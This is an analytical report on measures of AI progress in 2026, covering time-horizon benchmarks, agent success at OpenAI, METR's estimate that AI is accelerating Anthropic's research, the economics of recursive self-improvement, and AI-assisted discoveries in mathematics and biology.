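*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were more sensitive. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes made the horizons 28 to 47% longer.

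If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, it underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical expert. Its time horizons for the newest models would then be too short, and its estimated doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

For planning, an error in the current horizon matters less than an error in how fast it doubles. If the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, that is about 1.2 doublings, which moves the forecast date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Starting from 16 hours, changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the date by ten months.

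### What happens to tasks at OpenAI

On 18 November, OpenAI published success rates for research tasks that its staff had delegated to agents. Agents finished 46% of the tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

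METR's results suggest a figure much higher than 46%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its success falls with task length about as steeply as METR found for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, the logistic curve predicts that it will complete 80 to 90% of three-hour tasks.

The two measurements differ in ways that could explain much of this gap:

- OpenAI's tasks come from real projects, so an agent may need to know about earlier decisions that nobody wrote down. METR's tasks contain everything needed to solve them.
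- METR's scoring program accepts any work that passes its tests. In separate research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.
- An agent that needs one sentence of advice hasn't finished unaided, even if the advice took a researcher ten seconds.
- Researchers choose what to delegate. As agents improve, their users probably give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

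Agents can be useful even with a low rate of unaided success. OpenAI said in September that several of its teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now did much of that work (Fortune, 2026). A few users were comfortable running many agents at once, but most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. Some of the failures may therefore occur because people are still learning how to give an agent a task.

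### Naam's comparison and the replies to it

Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's data with METR's benchmark as well as with *AI 2027*. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so he estimated their benchmark horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At 80% success, the estimated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon he found inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one he found inside Google.

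Naam estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from his critics. One is that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, and METR's own measurements give this some support. The best 80% horizon would have had to double about every five weeks, much faster than METR has ever reported, to rise from the 3.1 hours METR measured for Anthropic's Mythos in May to 26.7 hours by September. Comparing 3.1 hours with OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 15. This comparison is rough because it uses different companies' models from different months, but it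 suggests that the gap is real and considerably smaller than 133-fold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so Naam could not include it. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares the best model anywhere with the work done at OpenAI, but not the 33-fold gap, because Naam matched the models for that comparison.

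The objection about impossible tasks is probably the most serious one for an 80% horizon. Real research includes requests that nobody could fulfil, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. A fairly small share of impossible tasks could therefore greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Human researchers would fail at these tasks too, so the best remedy would be to measure people's success rate on the same set of tasks.

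The improvement since March also makes it hard to believe that progress at real work is slow in general. A logistic curve through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours has a fairly gentle slope, and if the slope was the same in March, the rise from 23% to 46% means the internal horizon became about six times as long. Naam could still be right that growth was slow from June if most of this improvement came in the spring. Either way, a few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate.

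### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that AI is also improving quickly at messier work. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by people. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

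That is a 16-fold increase in 13 months, and the score nearly doubled with Fable 5.2 alone. The index is only partly the scale Wiblin wanted for messy work, because it doesn't give a task length that could be compared with METR's. But such a rapid rise is hard to reconcile with the view that agents improve only where a computer can check the answer.

Almost 59% of the results were still worse than a professional's. A freelance project is also easier to hand to an agent than most of an employee's work, because the client supplies a description and the necessary files, and the job ends when the freelancer delivers the product. The same model fell short in Hong's test on Epoch AI's office work. So an agent that can replace some freelancers may still be a poor substitute for the employee who hires them.

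### Why 50% and 80% horizons differ so much

METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Its 50% horizon was more than five times as long. The difference is so large because tasks that take people the same time can vary greatly in difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that it always fails at few of them.

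This also limits what a company can gain by letting an agent try again. If each attempt at a task independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But if the agent always fails at a third of the tasks, it can't complete more than 67% of them, however many times it tries.

Rearranging METR's curve gives the task length for any required success rate. GPT-5's two measured horizons imply that k is about 0.8, which gives the table's task lengths for 90% and 99%. The last two columns show how long the horizon at each success rate would take to reach today's 50% horizon if all horizons kept doubling at the same pace.

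| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | None | None |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 10 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 16 months | 27 months |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 33 months | 57 months |

The 99% row is the least reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The 90% row is also questionable because it falls in the range where Fithian found that a task's length hardly affects its difficulty.

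METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an exception. Its 50% horizon was about five times GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two and a half times GPT-5's, at roughly an hour. This could mean that reliability is falling behind, or only that METR's tasks were too short to measure the 50% horizon well.

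How much reliability a company needs depends mainly on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose an employee gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result and does the work by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent has a 46% chance of success, this saves time on average when the check takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. At the 25% success rate for complex inference coding, the check has to take less than 45 minutes. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth using if a competent person can quickly recognize its failures.

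Without that person to check the work, an insurer that let an agent settle 1,000 claims at 80% reliability would get about 200 of them wrong. At 99% it would still get about ten wrong, and it might not find out which ones until customers complained. Software companies can run automatic tests, so they can use agents on tasks near the 50% horizon now. An industry that can't detect mistakes cheaply may have to wait two or three years longer to use agents on tasks of the same length, even if the horizon keeps doubling every four months.

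## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The 2027 dates depend heavily on one investigation of one company, METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Other measures of AI progress have also accelerated, but they provide weaker evidence about the cause.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which also includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning (the later, trial-and-error stage of training), Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

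METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. But it knew when each had become available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might limit further acceleration. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement much more for the cause of the speed-up than for its size. Even the redacted evidence isn't decisive, since METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

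METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The public part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared the rate of score growth since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

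| Calculation | New growth rate divided by the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

The 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption produces the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Judging by the public benchmark scores alone, the acceleration could therefore be quite small.

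METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes a return to normal progress look like acceleration.

A single jump at the release of Mythos would be much less alarming than a lasting increase in speed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fitted quite well. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a more modest acceleration is still possible.

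Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. The public version of its August risk report, as Brinsa recounts, described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

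METR's least certain figure is the share of the acceleration caused by AI. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

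If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it supplied 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7-fold. Applying the same share to the all-developer figure gives only 1.3-fold. A forecast that starts from 1.7 therefore depends on the choice of benchmark data as well as on METR's guess about the cause.

### Signs from outside Anthropic

AI progress had accelerated once before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models.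 The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools. Progress may not have accelerated because developers had not trained models for such conditions, or there may have been too few older results to detect a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers.

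Epoch AI dates a 90% rise in the ECI's growth rate to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so Anthropic seems to have doubled a pace that was already fast. But the 2024 acceleration was almost as large, and a new training method is enough to explain it. Another such improvement could explain part of the 2026 acceleration.

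The sharpest recent change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which is more than it would fall in four years at the old rate.

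This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

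The ECI shows no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a possible explanation on 5 December. METR hypothesized that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, so a model that predicts text better might gain less from extended reasoning.

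gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the sudden fall in loss also has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Two years of progress at the old rate would reduce the loss by only 0.044, which is too little to explain the fall. However, the old rate includes the stalled years, and research at a normal rate would have built up a larger backlog.

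Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so AI was probably not the main cause of the improvement in 2026. The loss data confirm that OpenAI's pretraining improved very quickly this year, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

### Did experiment compute grow as well?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli considers this a major gap. When researchers become more productive, each has more ideas ready to test, so their company has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli thinks it would be crazy for Anthropic not to have done so. He expects extra experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's labour does.

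Epoch AI reports that most of the computing power AI companies pay for goes to experiments, so growth in compute could also affect the pace of research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. By then, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organization, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. Its data therefore don't show how much of the increase in experiments came from better agents and how much from more compute.

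Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to estimate the size of the effect. If experiment compute rose to twice its trend level and nothing else changed, AI progress would be 1.24 times as fast. This accounts for only about a quarter of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Experiment compute could matter as much as AI labour only if it rose to more than twice its trend level, or if something else, such as hiring, accounts for much of the rest.

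Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, the move was an indirect result of AI. Forecasters should still count it separately from AI labour, because a company has a limited number of chips it can move from other uses, while AI labour can keep growing as models improve.

### How much does AI help a researcher?

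If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, it must have made the company's researchers several times as productive. In October, Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and on average they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

OpenAI asked a better question in its November survey, because researchers had to say what they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. He converts both answers to a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times.

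Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which working n times as fast is worth about as much as having n² times the staff. A team that gives up 40% of its people keeps 60%, so the AI has to make up for a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, in staff. The square root of 1.67 gives a speed-up of about 1.3. Under the same rule, a sevenfold speed-up would be worth 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. At a twelvefold speed-up, it should prefer losing more than 99%. Tadepalli doubts these higher figures because he suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would agree to such a trade.

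OpenAI's survey probably underestimates the total effect of AI because its baseline was GPT-5.2, which was already a useful coding model when it came out in December 2025. However, that baseline is nearly right for measuring how much AI has accelerated research since late 2025. The bigger problem is that the survey covers OpenAI, while METR's estimate covers Anthropic.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that METR (2025) ran with software developers, those who could use AI took 19% longer on their tasks but believed AI was making them faster. Coding agents are far better now, so the 19% is out of date, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report, and said that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such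 questions.

A researcher can also work much faster without producing much more of value, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its May survey of AI users. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But the skipped experiments were presumably the less promising ones, so ten times as many experiments should bring much less than ten times as many discoveries.

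Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure, rather than self-reports, to estimate the effect on total research output. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that coding and other work contribute equally to output. If coding becomes eight times as productive and other work does not change, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

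Kwa's answer hardly depends on how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If it can't do so easily, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so coding must have sped up by more than eight times to produce the observed amount of code, but each extra line is worth less. These two effects almost cancel. Kwa's data are also evidence against other work being a strict bottleneck. If it were, extra code would be useless without more of everything else. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the time they spent on other work, so they would write at most twice as much useful code.

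The calculation's weak point is that it assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If the additional code is wordier or less useful, and the true increase is fourfold, the same calculation gives an uplift of 2. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

The table puts the figures on one scale using Cotra's formula, in which software progress grows with the square root of labour. It assumes experiment compute stayed on trend, and that training compute previously grew at between half and the full rate of software efficiency. The 2 and the 4 come from earlier Anthropic surveys, which Redwood Research discussed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

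| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Speed-up of AI progress it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, converted by Tadepalli | 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| Anthropic staff on Claude Opus 4.6 (median) | 2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Kwa, from code output | 2.8 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos | 4 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

In February, Dario Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%. The staff's median estimate for Opus 4.6 was then 2, for which the formula gives a similar speed-up. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making its staff work four times as fast.

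If nothing else had changed, a 1.9-fold speed-up would require a labour uplift of 5.5 to 7.8. If Anthropic's experiment compute was twice its trend level, an uplift of 2.8 to 3.9 would be enough. The lower end of this range matches Kwa's estimate for coding agents in the spring, and Anthropic's models have improved since. METR's estimate of the acceleration can therefore be right even if the staff polls are far too high, as long as experiment compute also grew. In that case, AI would account for perhaps a 1.3- to 1.7-fold speed-up, substantial but mostly below the figure in the newest 2027 forecasts.

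Tadepalli's other reason for doubt is Google DeepMind's recovery. He and others had stopped counting it among the leading laboratories, but its newest Gemini models have nearly caught up with the public models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its research automation results, however, look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If better internal models were already decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that its internal models may still be behind.

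### Does the effect compound or fade?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace may not double again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) summarizes a paper that the two wrote with seven other economists on whether AI's contribution to its own development could produce self-sustaining acceleration. Envisioning defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that maintains or increases its speed purely because AI's output feeds back into AI research.

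Whether AI's effect on research speed compounds or fades depends on how large each round of improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose AI makes research 10% faster, the resulting better AI adds another 8 percentage points, and the next adds 6.4. Each gain is 0.8 times the last, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and the total speedup levels off at 50%. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. After three rounds, research is 24% faster if the effect fades and 36% faster if it compounds. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to distinguish these paths, so a fading effect could have produced this year's acceleration just as well as a compounding one.

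*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence that the acceleration will continue for a while, though Anthropic redacted the details. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

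OpenAI expects bottlenecks as automation advances, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what its agents write. If agents did 80% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could become at most five times as fast.

Chips could impose a similar limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether labour can replace the compute used in experiments. In their basic model, it can. In a second model, where useful experiments get bigger as the best AI models do, labour and compute are complements, so extra labour adds little without extra chips. The data did not establish which model is right. With a fixed supply of chips, the feedback loop could continue under the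 first but would soon stall under the second.

Several kinds of data could distinguish compounding from fading:

| Data | If the effect compounds | If it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores that include unreleased models | Growth keeps getting faster through 2027 | Growth settles at its new rate or slows |
| Gains in software efficiency for a given amount of research effort | Fall more slowly than AI adds to the effort | Fall faster than AI adds to the effort |
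| Progress once experiment compute returns to its old growth rate | Still accelerates | Slows |
| What researchers would sacrifice to keep the newest model instead of the previous one | Increases with each model | Shrinks with each model |

Capability scores are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can't show by themselves whether AI caused the improvement, since a better training method or a larger budget would also raise them. A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a month. No leading company has published such a trial, and few would want to slow down their own researchers to run one.

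Public records avoid the problem of secrecy. METR's *Notes* describes a search for an acceleration in published discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. METR's researchers also separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But such contests use little computing power, so they reveal almost nothing about whether a chip shortage would stop the loop at a large company.

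The companies already have most of the data they would need. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their pretraining losses, but neither has published a history of its experiment compute alongside its gains in software efficiency. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted both.

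## Can AI make discoveries where answers are hard to check?

AI has reached the innovator level in mathematics, even under the stricter wording, which requires a system to develop innovations itself. Its progress in other fields is less clear, partly because new ideas there are harder to check. A computer can check a proof, but a biologist has to make a new protein and test it. It may take decades to learn whether a laboratory chose the right question to work on, and until then people can only use their judgement.

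### Results that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. In *Open No More*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reckoned that his field, theoretical computer science, had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. One manuscript gave a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and OpenAI's method lowered it to 2.25. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can lower it further, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

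The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also in November, was more of a collaboration. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Two organizations that develop Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) noted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change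 Everything*.

AI worked more independently when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid exponential growth. More precisely, they proposed that for some constant c greater than 0, every method needs 2^(cn) steps. The new method needs only

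2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where the O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn whatever c is.

Anthropic has not said who gave Claude the problem, but it was already famous. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. An OpenAI model found a similar method the same day, and a team spent ten days rewriting the model's unreadable first version.

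Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, which confirms that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file. Lean cannot confirm that the paper announces the same theorem, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) explains. Anthropic used AI models to compare the theorem in its file with the one in its paper. OpenAI's Lean file proved a slightly slower running time than its paper did, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. A volunteer then read both companies' formal statements, and another checked the step from the theoretical machine in the Lean proofs to an ordinary computer. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another simpler proof, from late November.

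The method has no practical use so far. If we ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2, the fraction in the exponent is 1 for 65,536 switches, so there is no gain. It falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, or about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow expects that no version will ever beat the software that engineers already use for such puzzles (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Other discoveries that computers can check are useful immediately. In November OpenAI announced that an automated system had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and written patches for them. The flaws let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control of it.

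AI is also making more of mathematics checkable. In February OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems that experts had set as a challenge, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish whether a proof was correct without expert review. Since then, Claude has translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a job that Anthropic said people had expected to take years. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same said that this taught us nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what such translation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Translation this fast could give AI companies far more checked proofs on which to train their models, but it doesn't help in subjects that have no formal language to translate into.

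### Results that need a laboratory

In November OpenAI used its general-purpose GPT-6 models to design new proteins, a job that usually requires specialized biology models. Specialized models still helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) by the news site UA.News.

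An 11% success rate is useful if each test is cheap. If every design had an independent 11% chance of binding its target, a laboratory would need to test 26 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. It might need many more for a difficult target, because all the designs could fail for the same reason. A protein can also bind its target without doing anything useful to it.

Another result from biology led to a dispute over credit. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had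 shared with Claude. He thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research. Laboratory tests and proof checkers can show that a discovery is real, but not where the idea came from. If an AI got the decisive idea from a person, its discovery is much weaker evidence that AI can innovate by itself.

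### Questions that only judgement or time can settle

This autumn's proofs are weak evidence that AI can choose good research questions, because mathematicians had identified the most famous of these problems long ago. A result from August is a partial exception. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found something new about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. It then offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them, according to Anthropic. Claude recognized that an unplanned result was worth reporting, which is part of good research.

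Scientists already use AI to think about what to study. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November report on how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. These self-reports show only that AI's suggestions are popular. We would learn more if experts rated research proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, then compared their ratings with the results of the research some years later.

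AI has done badly on the more direct tests. Designing an evaluation is much like designing an experiment, and the evaluations that models designed for METR in November were useless. The Andon Labs shop and café lost money, but two small businesses are weak evidence of how well AI handles strategy.

None of the discoveries above tests clinical judgement or social skill. Clinical judgement is especially hard to measure because many patients recover whatever their doctor does. If an AI's advice raised the share of patients who recover from 88% to 90%, a trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. Developers can't repeat such a trial thousands of times to train a model, as they can with a proof checker. For social skills, such as calming an angry customer or earning a colleague's trust, people often disagree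 even about what counts as success.

Understanding also depends on human judgement, even in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's October manuscripts as a form of "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes that it is true, but has so far given mathematicians little idea why.

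### Does checking explain the success?

People can benefit from an AI that is usually wrong if they have a reliable way to check its answers. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have received more than 3,700. Suppose an AI answers every problem and is right 10% of the time. If an expert approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, half of the approved answers are wrong. If the proof checker Lean did the checking instead, practically none of the approved answers would be wrong. The same AI could therefore transform mathematics but be close to useless in a subject where experts have only their own judgement.

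The share of approved answers that are correct rises quickly as the AI improves. If the AI were right half the time, 90% of the answers the same expert approves would be correct. AI could therefore become a useful innovator in these other subjects some time after it does in mathematics, even if nobody invents a better way to check its work.

The choice of problems also makes AI look better than it is. Scientific American noted that AI companies search the literature for open problems their models can solve, and seem to keep finding easy ones that only looked hard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggested that a problem's reputation for being hard leads experts and students to spend less time on it, so an easy solution can go unnoticed for years. This plausibly explains some of the 372 problems, but not the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than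 160 years.

Easy checking can't fully explain which problems AI solves, because Lean could also have checked proofs of the problems AI failed to solve. The open problem P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow thinks it needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he told readers not to expect an AI solution soon. But he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

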